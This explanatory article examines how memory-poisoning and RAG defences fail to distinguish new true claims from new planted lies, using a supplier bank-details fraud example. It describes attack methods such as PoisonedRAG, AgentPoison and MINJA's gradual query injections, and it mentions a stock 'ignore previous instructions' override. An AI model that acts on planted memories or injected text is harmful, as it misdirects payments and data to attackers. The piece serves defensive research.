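# The cold-start dilemma: how AI systems decide whether to trust information with no track record

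## What is the cold-start dilemma?

The cold-start dilemma is a problem in designing AI systems that store information for later use. Attackers can plant false statements in these systems, so a common defence is to stop a piece of information from influencing the system until other sources agree with it, it has worked well before, or its source has a good record. A true statement that has just arrived has none of this support, and neither does a newly planted lie, so a filter that requires such support treats them the same way.

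Suppose a company entrusts its accounts to an AI agent, which here means a language model that can read email and operate software, such as a payment system, with little supervision. An email arrives saying that one of the company's suppliers has changed banks and giving the new account number. The supplier may have sent it, since suppliers do change banks, or a fraudster may have sent it to divert the next payment. In either case, the agent has never seen the account before.

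The trick works on people too. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a trusted business contact to commit fraud. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from it at $3 billion for 2025. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an attack on software agents that closely resembles the supplier case. An attacker sends an email falsely saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to message that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

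### How an agent stores and reuses information

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and each new session starts with those same weights and no record of earlier sessions. Agent memory adds a store outside the model, often a text file or a database. The agent repeatedly writes information to this store, retrieves it and acts on it.

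In the supplier case, the agent first processes the email and stores a record of it. Torres and colleagues list summaries, extracted facts, useful sequences of steps and verbatim text as the kinds of record agents keep. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents memory products that turn hedged remarks into assertions, so "we may be moving banks" can be stored as fact. When an invoice arrives weeks later, the memory system searches for relevant entries and places them in the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The model reads the invoice and the remembered account number together, then calls the payment tool.

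*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle with two equations. Let Mₜ₋₁ be the memory after the previous session and xₜ the new request. The system retrieves cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), runs the session, and updates the memory to Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of everything that happened in the session. Retrieval uses only the memory and the request, so if the update didn't preserve the sender's address, or the doubts a reader might have had about the email, the agent can't get them back from memory when it pays.

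Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, uses a similar search on a collection of documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. First, a retriever converts the question and every text in the collection into vectors and picks the k texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The language model then answers with those texts in its context. Because similarity measures whether a text is on the topic, the retriever can pick a false text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes RAG, which draws on a mostly static body of knowledge, from an agent's memory, which grows and changes through the agent's own activity.

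Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from experience after its initial training. This can happen in two ways. If the weights stay fixed, the agent learns by adding to its external store. In *TAME* (2026), for example, each item in the memory bank holds a past query, the lesson the agent drew from handling it, a running estimate between 0 and 1 of how useful the lesson has been, and a note about its risks. If the weights change, the system trains further on new data and the experience becomes part of the model, which makes mistakes harder to undo. An operator can find and delete a false line in a text file, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that correcting a fact in a system that keeps its memories in a matrix of numbers requires evidence of which updates produced it.

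### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful content in an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. Attackers often don't need to break into the system, because agents read emails and web pages that anyone can write.

Early studies tested attacks on document collections. Zou and colleagues chose target questions and a wrong answer for each, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. For each question, they wrote texts made of two passages, one to get the retriever to pick the text and one to get a model that reads it to give the wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that produce the outcome the attacker wanted) was 90%.

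Later in 2024, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents. The agent retrieves the planted records when a request contains a particular trigger phrase, and otherwise behaves almost normally. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the retriever returned the planted records in 82% of cases and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. However, the attacker must be able to put records directly into the store.

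*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that removes that requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent follows the remark in its reasoning and stores that reasoning in memory. Over further queries, the attacker shortens the remark until the stored question looks like an ordinary one. When a real user later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and looks up patient B instead. On average, 98.2% of the injections entered memory and 76.8% of the attacks succeeded.

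Benchmarks from 2026 track poisoned memories for longer and across more systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) scores separately whether poisoned information is written to memory and whether it is later retrieved. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds lies that attackers split across several innocent-looking records, and lies that stay dormant until a certain task comes up. In *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), planted notes kept taking effect over five later rounds with no measurable decay. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems and found all of them susceptible, though to very different degrees. *MemSecBench* (2026) also covers repairs, including those that delete legitimate memories along with the poisoned ones.

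### What the filter sees

A trust-earning filter is any rule that withholds influence from information until agreement, successful use, or its source's record supports it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) applies one to the agents that write to a shared memory. In its evaluation, each agent starts with a trust score of 0.667, equivalent to two good marks and one bad, and consistent behaviour raises the score. Honest agents reach 0.945. An agent that behaves well for 100 operations and then starts writing contradictory content drops from 0.902 to 0.249. The filter therefore separates good agents from bad once they have a record of behaviour.

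Before that, it can't. A formula from a deployed system, in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), makes this easy to check. Agents and people vote stored memories up or down, and each group's votes enter the trust score through the average

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m),

where v is the number of votes, R the share of them that are positive, C = 0.5 a neutral starting value, and m a constant that sets how many votes it takes to move away from neutral. When v = 0, B equals C, whatever the memory contains. A fresh memory with a working example and a list of caveats scores 7.0 out of 10 before anybody votes, and this holds for a correct memory and for a planted one that has the same features. The system's designers also show that four unanimous votes lift the score only to 7.71, which is good protection against an attacker with a few fake votes. It is also what happens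 to a correct memory after four honest votes.

In general, let h be the track record of a claim and w(h) the weight that the filter gives the claim. A claim is novel if the system has never seen it before and its source has no record either. For every novel claim, h is empty, so the filter gives a new truth and a new lie the same weight, w(empty). A designer can set this weight high and let in both, set it low and shut out both, or choose a middling value, which still gives the lie as much influence as the truth.

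An experiment in *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tested a filter of this kind. The experimenters fed simulated actors one scripted falsehood through their usual channel for outside information and varied only the declared level of trust in that channel. Actors with declared trust accepted the falsehood and wasted roughly nine hundred actions per run on it, about as many as actors with no filter, while actors with declared distrust wasted none. The paper calls this mechanism "a threshold, not a truth filter", which seems right. The distrustful actors did well because the message happened to be false, and the filter would also have blocked a true message with the same label.

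The argument assumes that a filter relies on track record alone. A filter might do better if it also used provenance, the record of which channel or party a piece of information came from, or vouching, where an already trusted party endorses a claim so that it doesn't have to earn trust by itself. The wording of a claim can't in general settle whether it is true. Provenance doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *MemSentry* (2026) gives every message from an unknown outside sender a source trust of 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an honest new supplier's first email would also score 0.0.

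The problem is older than AI agents. *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Friedman and Resnick, studies online communities in which anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name. Cooperation survives there if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members for a while. Friedman and Resnick regard this as an inherent social cost, since honest newcomers are treated poorly too. Newcomers can eventually build a reputation, but a change of bank details may matter for only one payment, due within days, which leaves no time to build a track record.

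### Four cases for testing a filter

A novel claim may be true or false, and the store may or may not already hold a claim on the same subject. If it does, the stored claim is the incumbent, and the new one would replace or contradict it. These two distinctions give four cases, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It fills a gap** | A newly hired supplier sends its bank details; none are on file. | A fraudster poses as the newly hired supplier and sends his own. |
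| **It contradicts an incumbent** | A long-standing supplier has really changed banks. | A fraudster's account would replace the supplier's correct one. |

In the top row there is nothing to compare the claim with, so a consistency check cannot help. In the bottom row the check flags both claims. As part of their defence, Torres and colleagues propose a screen that drops a retrieved memory if it contradicts existing trusted information. This catches the fraudster, but on its face it also catches the supplier who has changed banks. They do test their agents on facts that really change, such as extended deadlines. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) examines the false update directly, using an attacker who repeats a false value W to overwrite an established belief V. Observations from low-trust channels cannot change the belief, which is the right result for the bottom right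 cell. But a true update through the same channel would not change it either.

The mistakes also have different consequences. If the agent rejects a new supplier's real details, the supplier waits for its money and probably complains. If it rejects a true update, it may keep paying into an account the supplier has closed, while everything appears to be in order. One case can also lead to the other. If the agent accepts a lie about a supplier it has no record of, the lie becomes the record, and the real supplier's details will contradict it when they arrive.

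An evaluation that contains only attacks looks at the right-hand column alone. A filter that rejects everything new gets a perfect score there.

### Two neighbouring problems

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the model reads contains a command to the model, for instance to ignore its previous instructions. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compares such a command with a poisoned memory, a snippet of ordinary chat in which the assistant tells a user that he has 15 Spotify playlists when he has 20. A rule or a classifier can look for commands because they have a recognisable form, but the only thing wrong with the playlist snippet is the number. When falsehoods of this sort made up 1.2% of the stored memories, accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The supplier email is more like the playlist snippet than the command, because every genuine notice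 of this kind also asks the reader to use a new account.

In practice the two attacks overlap, which limits how well the attack figures above apply to the dilemma. Many of the planted texts in the 2026 benchmarks are instructions. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe an email that makes an agent forward all future invoices to the attacker. Results on such texts show how long planted content survives and how readily agents act on it. They are weaker evidence about plain lies, because a detector for commands might stop some of the instructions but would miss lies, which contain no commands.

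The other related problem gives the dilemma its name. A recommender system, such as the one behind a film service, has a cold start when a user or an item has little or no history of interactions. *EviRec* (2026), which recommends places to visit, faces the same ambiguity, because a score near zero may mean either that a place is irrelevant or that it is too new to have collected any evidence. It addresses this by telling the system which places are new. The usual fallback for new items, according to *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), is to use their content. This makes sense for films, since genre and cast help predict who will like them. Neither method helps with the bank details, because both accounts are new and an account number doesn't show who owns it. A recommender can also experiment by showing a new film to a few people and learning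 from what they do, and a bad recommendation does little harm. The accounts agent could learn from a trial payment too, but if the account is the fraudster's, the money will be gone before the agent finds out.

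## Can a filter tell a new truth from a new lie by reading it?

Even when a claim has no track record, a filter can examine its wording, sender, arrival time, and fit with what the store already holds. These features help only if true and false claims differ on them, and probability theory shows how much help to expect.

### A limit on every filter

Let X be everything the filter observes about a novel claim. X has one distribution, P, when the claim is true and another, Q, when it is a planted lie. A filter is a function a(X) that gives the probability of accepting a claim with features X. Keyword lists and language models used as judges both fit this description.

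The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. When X takes discrete values,

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no observation can occur under both. The filter accepts truths at the rate Σ a(x)P(x) and lies at the rate Σ a(x)Q(x), so the difference between the two rates is

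Σ a(x)[P(x) − Q(x)] ≤ Σ [P(x) − Q(x)], summed only over x with P(x) > Q(x),
= TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds because a(x) is between 0 and 1. Dropping the negative terms and setting a(x) to 1 in the positive ones can only raise the sum. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit for a filter that favours lies.

At distance zero, then, every filter accepts truths and lies at the same rate, and at small distances a filter can do only slightly better. If the distance is 0.1, a company that wants to accept 95% of genuine changes of bank details must also accept at least 85% of fraudulent ones. If it wants to stop 90% of the frauds, it can accept at most 20% of the genuine changes. A better filter can get closer to the limit, but raising the limit requires more information about the claim, such as the result of a phone call to the supplier.

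The attacker also influences the distance between P and Q, because he writes the lies. He can copy a genuine notice word for word and change only the account number, which brings Q very close to P on everything except the channel the message came through.

*SMSR* (2026) proves a related theorem about agent memory. The theorem covers deterministic filters that use only a memory's content and the user's query, and its proof constructs a fluent, on-topic text that passes despite containing a false claim. This worst-case result gives the attacker one text that works, whereas the limit above concerns rates and also covers filters that decide partly at random. The construction is convincing against filters that test relevance or fluency, but less so against a judge that happens to have the fact in question.

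### Screening the text for signs of an attack

Karunanidhi tested whether the working filter in Aegis, an open-source memory layer, would refuse plain lies. For each of 120 questions about a user's past chats, a language model received the question and its true answer, invented a plausible wrong answer, and wrote three short exchanges asserting it in the question's key words. Aegis screens every new memory with checks on length and format, then a detector for passwords and personal data, then rules for injected commands, and finally a language model that classifies what remains. It refused none of the 360 false memories.

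The pipeline does well on the attacks it was built for. It flagged 83.2% of 250 prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads, and only 3.5% of a set of harmless sentences full of words that often set off such detectors. But the attacks it catches have a visible form, such as strings that look like credentials. Many of the injections contain such strings, so the password detector alone flagged 62.0% of them. The rules for injected commands added nothing on this set.

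The playlist memory, which records 15 playlists when the user has 20, has no such form. A filter that had the true number could reject the lie, but then, as Karunanidhi points out, it would not need the memory. Without that number, the filter has to judge by what true and false statements about playlists look like across all the users it might serve. Some users have 15 playlists and some have 20, so the two statements look equally plausible, and the distance between P and Q is close to zero.

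In a separate run on clean data, the pipeline rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges as suspected credential leaks. That is only 0.088%, but everything the screen rejected in this run was true.

Karunanidhi tested one system and argues that the result extends to other content screens. The argument is strongest for private facts, such as a playlist count or an account number. A language model can compare public facts with what it learned in training, so it could reject the statement that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, the example from Zou and colleagues' attack. But if OpenAI appointed a new head after the model's training ended, the same knowledge would make the model more likely to reject a true report.

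Some screens treat novelty as a warning sign. Torres and colleagues propose a retrieval screen in which a language model compares each memory with known properties of attacks, including "unverifiable external claims". A supplier's real new account number fits that description until somebody verifies it. The defences that Gao and colleagues test include a filter that looks for semantic or statistical outliers, and the first memory on any new subject would be one. They also test a language model that judges each candidate memory from its text, its source label and a summary of the existing memory, without seeing the later requests that might make the candidate harmful.

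*MemForm* (2026) puts plausible fabricated observations in a separate attack class and hides all attack labels from the defences. More benchmarks should do this, since an average over all attacks can hide a score near zero on these fabrications.

### Asking a model how much to trust a memory

A system can ask a language model for an overall trust score instead of looking for particular signs. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried this with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. They sent the agent 101 requests containing an instruction to treat one patient's number as another's. A guard running on the same model as the agent scored each candidate memory from 0 to 1, based on how safe the agent's code was, how relevant the code was to the question, and whether the answer was right. Further checks adjusted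 the score, and the system stored only memories with high scores.

The result depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and the highest score was 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so the score could not be used to tell which stored memories were safe, and a second check at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

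This failure is worse than the limit requires. The poisoned requests contained explicit instructions marked with the word "Knowledge:", which was on the guard's keyword list. The two kinds of memory therefore looked quite different, but the defence made poor use of the difference. The set-up also helped the defence by letting it compare the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a hospital would not have. Lies without such instructions should be even harder for a score of this kind to detect.

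### Comparing a claim with what is already stored

A filter can also ask whether a claim fits with what the system already knows. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, built such a check for a group of agents that debate a question using a shared memory. The memory is a graph of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Anna", "lives in", "Leeds". Before a new fact enters, a write gate computes

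ρ = c · (w₁g + w₂b + w₃κ) · (1 − γ),

where c is the writer's credibility, g measures whether the graph already contains the subject and the object, b how closely the graph connects them, κ whether the relation suits them, and γ is a penalty for contradicting a stored fact. The w's are weights. The gate accepts the fact if ρ is at least the median score of the facts accepted so far.

To attack the gate, Khan and colleagues took 122 questions and planted one false fact for each. Each false fact kept the true fact's subject and relation but replaced its object with another of the same type from elsewhere in the graph, so Anna might now live in another person's city. The gate rejected none of them. Khan and colleagues then tried three repairs: scoring old facts against the complete graph, comparing overwriting facts only with earlier overwriting facts, and making the penalty for a contradiction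 depend on how well supported the old fact was. With all three repairs, the gate rejected 3 of the 122.

Every lie used an object that the graph already contained, while only 53% of the true answers did. The groundedness term g therefore scores a lie higher than a true fact that mentions something for the first time. Only a restatement of a fact already in the graph scores higher than the lie. After the repairs, lies scored about 0.44 and true restatements about 0.83, both above the threshold of near 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 would have rejected a typical lie and kept a typical restatement, but it would also have rejected true first mentions because their groundedness scores are lower than those of the lies.

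In this experiment, whether the graph already contains the object separates truths from lies by a distance of at least 0.47, but the gate favors familiar objects, which are more common among the lies. Reversing the rule to accept only unfamiliar objects would reject the 53% of true answers that use familiar ones, and an attacker could soon get past it by inventing a name.

The gate also did harm. Khan and colleagues reran the debate with a wider retrieval setting, which let the planted contradictions reach the agents. Switching the gate on lowered the F1 score by 0.075. This score measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 9 of 122, a difference too small to mean much. The gate controls both which facts enter and when a new fact retires an old one. It rejected 3 facts and retired 123, and some of the retired facts were true.

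The results come from one language model and from lies built to a template, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. The explanation should still apply, because any attacker who has seen the system's vocabulary can use it to write lies. Khan and colleagues conclude that it is useful to compare a new claim with the existing one, and their debaters did better when they saw both. This comparison can reveal a conflict but not which claim is right.

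### Checking a memory against its evidence

Another check is whether the record of past conversations supports a proposed memory. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that agents had written from long conversations, each with citations to the passages behind it. The citations alone did not support 42.5% of the memories in one dataset and 51.0% in the other. When they added up to 12 more passages from earlier conversations, they found support for about 60% of the unsupported memories. A verifier that read only the citations would have had good reason to reject many valid memories.

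Three language models then decided which memories to admit. Of the 391 memories with a settled label, 313 were valid and 78 unsupported. The table shows how often each model admitted each kind with citations only, with more history, and with more history plus a separate check of each claim and relation in the memory.

| Model | Evidence and method | Valid memories admitted | Unsupported memories admitted | Difference in points |
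|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations only | 90.4% | 84.6% | 5.8 |
| | More history | 90.1% | 80.8% | 9.3 |
| | More history, separate checks | 90.7% | 76.9% | 13.8 |
| Gemma | Citations only | 83.7% | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| | More history | 97.1% | 76.9% | 20.2 |
| | More history, separate checks | 93.9% | 59.0% | 34.9 |
| Llama | Citations only | 94.6% | 83.3% | 11.3 |
| | More history | 97.4% | 89.7% | 7.7 |
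| | More history, separate checks | 97.4% | 88.5% | 8.9 |

The total variation distance limits the quantity in the last column. That quantity is small in most rows, even though the model here often has the evidence it needs to tell valid memories from unsupported ones. Giving Gemma and Llama more history led them to keep more valid memories, but also to admit more unsupported ones.

Liu and Zhao trace part of the difficulty to what they call the distributed-evidence paradox. A valid memory often combines facts from several conversations, so a verifier has to allow such combinations. But individually plausible facts also make a false combination look more plausible. In one real case, the history recorded separately that a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and that she had a supportive social circle. The agent stored a memory that she was already building the academy with that circle's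 support. In controlled tests with evidence spread over several passages, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid memories when it judged each memory as a whole and 11.4% when it checked the parts. Replacing the plausible facts with irrelevant passages cut the acceptance of invalid memories from 65–88% to at most 10%.

Stricter checking can also make models reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four additional true details about valid memories, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed.

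The errors in these memories came from agents summarising badly, not from planted lies, so the numbers are indirect evidence about attacks. A more basic problem for the cold-start dilemma is that checking a memory against the history tests whether the agent recorded an email faithfully, not whether the email was true. If an email announces a supplier's new account, a memory that the supplier has announced one matches the email perfectly, whoever sent it.

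### What screens do catch

Screening can still help. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 360 attacks of six types from the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The poisoned memory left the agent's answer unaffected in 40.0% of cases without screening, 85.0% when a language model screened memories before storage, 82.2% with screening at retrieval instead, and 88.6% with both.

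Goel and colleagues gave the screening model separate policies for storage and retrieval. The storage policy targets leaked credentials and unsafe instructions, such as forwarding data to outsiders or switching off safeguards, and exempts "ordinary facts/preferences". The retrieval policy targets instructions to skip two-factor checks or trust outside scripts, including instructions phrased as facts about company policy. Such texts differ greatly from ordinary memories in the actions they call for, and a screen can use that difference to detect them. The storage policy's exemption covers a false playlist count and, on a plain reading, a supplier's new account number.

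The figures also make the screens look somewhat better than they are. Goel and colleagues developed the policies using examples from the benchmark. The test contained no harmless memories, so a screen that blocked everything would have scored at least as well. In one of the six attack types, the later question repeated the malicious instruction, so blocking the memory could not fully remove that instruction.

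Attackers who tune their texts for the retriever may also leave traces. Gowda (2026) describes MEMSAD, a detector that looks for unusual similarity scores, supported by a theorem that ties those scores to the retriever's objective. Such a detector has a signal to measure when the attacker has optimised the text, but Karunanidhi's liars did great damage without this optimisation.

### MemShield and coordinated writes

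A filter can ignore the text and look at who wrote the memories and when. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) does this for batches of memories that a retriever returns together, usually four. It computes three numbers for each batch: the share of pairs written close together in time, one minus the ratio of distinct writers to entries, and the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session label. It flags the batch if a weighted combination of these numbers is above a threshold.

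In the MemShield example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The retriever returns four entries: three false ones, written by one account in one session within four seconds, and an older, genuine definition by another writer. The four entries form six pairs, and three of those pairs are close in time, giving 0.50. Two writers for four entries gives another 0.50, and three of the four entries share a session, giving 0.75. The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without calling a language model.

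If the metadata look normal, a language model judges each entry separately. Across 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, the judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average. The complete system caught 99%, as did the metadata check by itself. When the attacker varied his accounts, the spacing of his writes and his context tags together, the rate fell to 47%. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude single planted entries from the start, because there are no other entries they could be coordinated with. A fraudster's email about a supplier's bank account is one such entry.

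Honest writers can also produce coordinated batches. Suppose a newly hired supplier sends its address, tax number, contact person and bank details in four messages in one thread within a few minutes. The three numbers are then 1, 0.75 and 1, all higher than in the sandwich example. Since all three have positive weights, the combined score would also be higher, above 0.91, and MemShield would flag the supplier. New subjects often enter memory in one burst like this, while old ones accumulate entries from different writers over months.

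### Does the false-alarm bound cover new content?

MemShield's language-model judge comes with a guarantee about false alarms, which sounds like what an honest newcomer needs. The judge gives each entry a probability of being malicious, and the highest of these is the batch's score M. To set the threshold τ, Deshmukh and colleagues score N batches that they know to be clean. For a new clean batch they then show that

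Pr(M > τ) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1),

which for α = 0.05 and N = 30 is about 0.082.

The proof uses split conformal prediction, which works by counting ranks. Suppose the threshold is the second highest of the 30 clean scores. A new clean batch exceeds it only if its score is among the top two of all 31. If the new batch is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 31 batches is equally likely, the probability is at most 2/31, or about 0.065. This bound holds no matter how good or bad the judge is.

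However, it covers only the judge. The metadata check adds more false alarms because about 5% of clean batches exceed its threshold. Across all 48 combinations, the complete system flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average, and in 23 combinations it flagged more than 10%. The rate for each combination is rough because it is based on only 30 clean batches.

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption when clean batches keep arriving from the same mix of writers and subjects. New content breaks it almost by definition, because the judge sees the text, writer, date and context tag, and a new supplier differs from the calibration batches in most of these. A different detector shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that the detector's false-alarm rate was first measured on sessions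 that contained poison but leaked no data. A later measurement used ordinary sessions, in which agents looked up meeting times or contacts and then sent an email, and the rate reached 57.6% in the worst condition.

Even if exchangeability holds for clean traffic as a whole, the guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate across that traffic. If 5% of clean batches contain a new claim, the judge could flag all of them and still stay within the 8.2% limit, as long as it flagged few others. Nearly all the false alarms would then fall on batches with honest new claims.

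An operator could respond by calibrating only on new claims, using 30 or more that later turned out to be true, so that the guarantee applies to the right group. But under the limit from the start of this section, a judge that flags at most 8.2% of new truths can flag new lies at a rate of at most 8.2% plus the total variation distance between new truths and new lies. For well-copied fake notices about a bank account, that distance is close to zero, so the judge would miss more than nine in ten of them.

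## Can new information earn trust through agreement or its source's record?

When the text of a claim doesn't show whether it is true, a filter can check whether other memories or documents agree with it, or whether its source has a record of being right. Agreement and a track record both take time to build up, so it is hard to judge a claim that only one source makes or one from a source the system has never dealt with.

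### Agreement among an agent's memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against memories that look harmless until a particular request makes them dangerous. For example, advice to deal with urgent emails first is reasonable for an office assistant, but it helps an attacker whose phishing email claims to be urgent. A-MemGuard therefore evaluates memories by the conclusions an agent would draw from them.

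When a request arrives, the agent retrieves several related memories. For each one, the model writes a separate explanation of how the memory bears on the request, and A-MemGuard reduces this explanation to a chain of entities and relations. It scores how far each chain deviates from the whole set, discards the memories whose chains deviate too much, and saves those chains in a second store, the lesson memory. Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard also turns the agent's plan into a chain. If the lesson memory contains a similar chain, the agent must reconsider the plan.

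In tests on an agent for hospital records, this defense cut the attack success rate by more than 97%. It cut the success rate of attacks that enter memory through ordinary-looking queries by more than 60%. Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are legitimate and only a small fraction malicious. Under that assumption, disagreement with the majority is a useful warning sign, although true updates also disagree with it.

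Suppose the accounts agent retrieves four past payments to a supplier's old account and one notice of a new account. Four chains lead to the old account and one to the new, so the notice stands out whether the supplier or a fraudster sent it. If the supplier sent it, treating it as suspect is a mistake that may last, because the chain leading to the new account is now in the lesson memory and will count against that account the next time the agent plans to pay it. For a newly hired supplier, the agent may find only one relevant memory, so there is no majority to compare it with.

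### When only one document has the answer

Defences for document retrieval also rely on agreement. Ordinary RAG puts all retrieved passages into one context, so a single malicious passage can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

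By default, RobustRAG works with ten passages. The model gives an answer from each passage or replies "I don't know". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps those with a count of at least

μ = min(αn, β),

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short questions, α = 0.2 and β = 3. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords alone, which it gets in alphabetical order without their counts.

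RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it comes from at least 20% of the passages that produced an answer. A keyword from a single passage is therefore removed when six or more passages produced answers. This is how it stops planted keywords. With one malicious passage among ten, attacks succeeded in 37% to 100% of cases against ordinary RAG, depending on the model and task, and in at most 15% against RobustRAG.

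Xiang and colleagues also compute a guarantee for multiple-choice questions, where each passage counts as one vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by more votes than there are malicious passages, nothing an attacker writes in those passages can change the result. Against one malicious passage, this guaranteed a correct answer to about 70% of the questions. A correct answer that appears in only one passage leads by at most one vote, so it can never have this guarantee. Xiang and colleagues accept this restriction because they consider the problem solvable "only when useful benign passages outnumber malicious ones".

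*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with separate answers. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents, using the search engine's ranking as a rough record of reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it hard to reach the top places because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation.

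The table applies these rules to a correct answer that appears in one of ten retrieved passages. It assumes that the models extract answers and detect contradictions without error, and that the opposing passages agree with each other.

| Method | No other passage answers | One contradicts it | Two contradict it | Nine contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Wins | Ties | Loses | Loses |
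| RobustRAG | Kept | Both answers kept | Both answers kept | Removed |
| ReliabilityRAG | Kept | Kept if ranked higher | Removed | Removed |

A planted lie in the same position would get the same treatment from all three methods. They accept it if it fills a gap and reject it if it contradicts enough other passages.

Shen and colleagues prove that their method keeps exactly the honest documents if fewer than half are malicious and the contradiction detector makes no mistakes. But the proof assumes that honest documents never contradict each other, which fails when a fact changes. If a company has just appointed a new chief executive, nine older pages and one current page can all be honest, but the method keeps the nine outdated pages and drops the current one.

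Language models lean towards the majority even without a defence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) reports a test with 200 questions, each with two correct answers and no misinformation in the documents. One document supported the first answer, and between one and three supported the second. As more documents supported the second answer, the performance of two ordinary methods fell by up to 8%, because they increasingly left out the first.

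Most defences from 2026 still assume an honest majority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from random subsets of passages, and its default test makes 20% of the passages malicious. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents whose internal representation in a language model is an outlier, and its guarantee holds if most documents are honest. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) explicitly requires malicious content to be in the minority. *RAGShield* (2026), which checks figures in government documents, tolerates ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ compromised sources when a claim has k sources, which means one out of three but none if the claim has one or two.

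Defences also differ in how they treat agreement between documents. One described in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) promotes documents that resemble many others and demotes isolated ones. *GuardRAG* (2026) instead removes suspicious clusters, since texts planted together tend to resemble each other. Its stated limitations are that it can mistake honest documents in close agreement for a coordinated attack, and that a few planted documents may leave too weak a pattern to detect.

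*ShieldRAG* (2026) takes a more promising approach to an answer that only one document supports. It gets a candidate answer from each document, then builds a new search query for each candidate. This could recover a true answer if the first search missed other documents that support it. It can't help when no second document exists yet, and an attacker can plant texts for the second search as well.

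### Testing admission to a shared memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested several filters on teams of agents that share a memory. In their benchmark, CPB-Live, six agents work for six rounds. Each round, the agents read their assigned sources, retrieve beliefs from the shared memory and propose new claims. A filter selects which claims to store, and all the agents can retrieve the stored claims from the next round on. At the end, a separate model, the consumer, answers a question using only the shared memory. Li and colleagues invented the facts so that the models couldn't know them from training. They ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

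One of the filters, A-MemGuard's consistency check, received each proposed claim with its cited sources and the five most similar beliefs in memory. It rejected no false claims with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Claude, it withheld about a third of the true claims. Li and colleagues explain that the false claims arrived with source text that supported them, so the check found them consistent.

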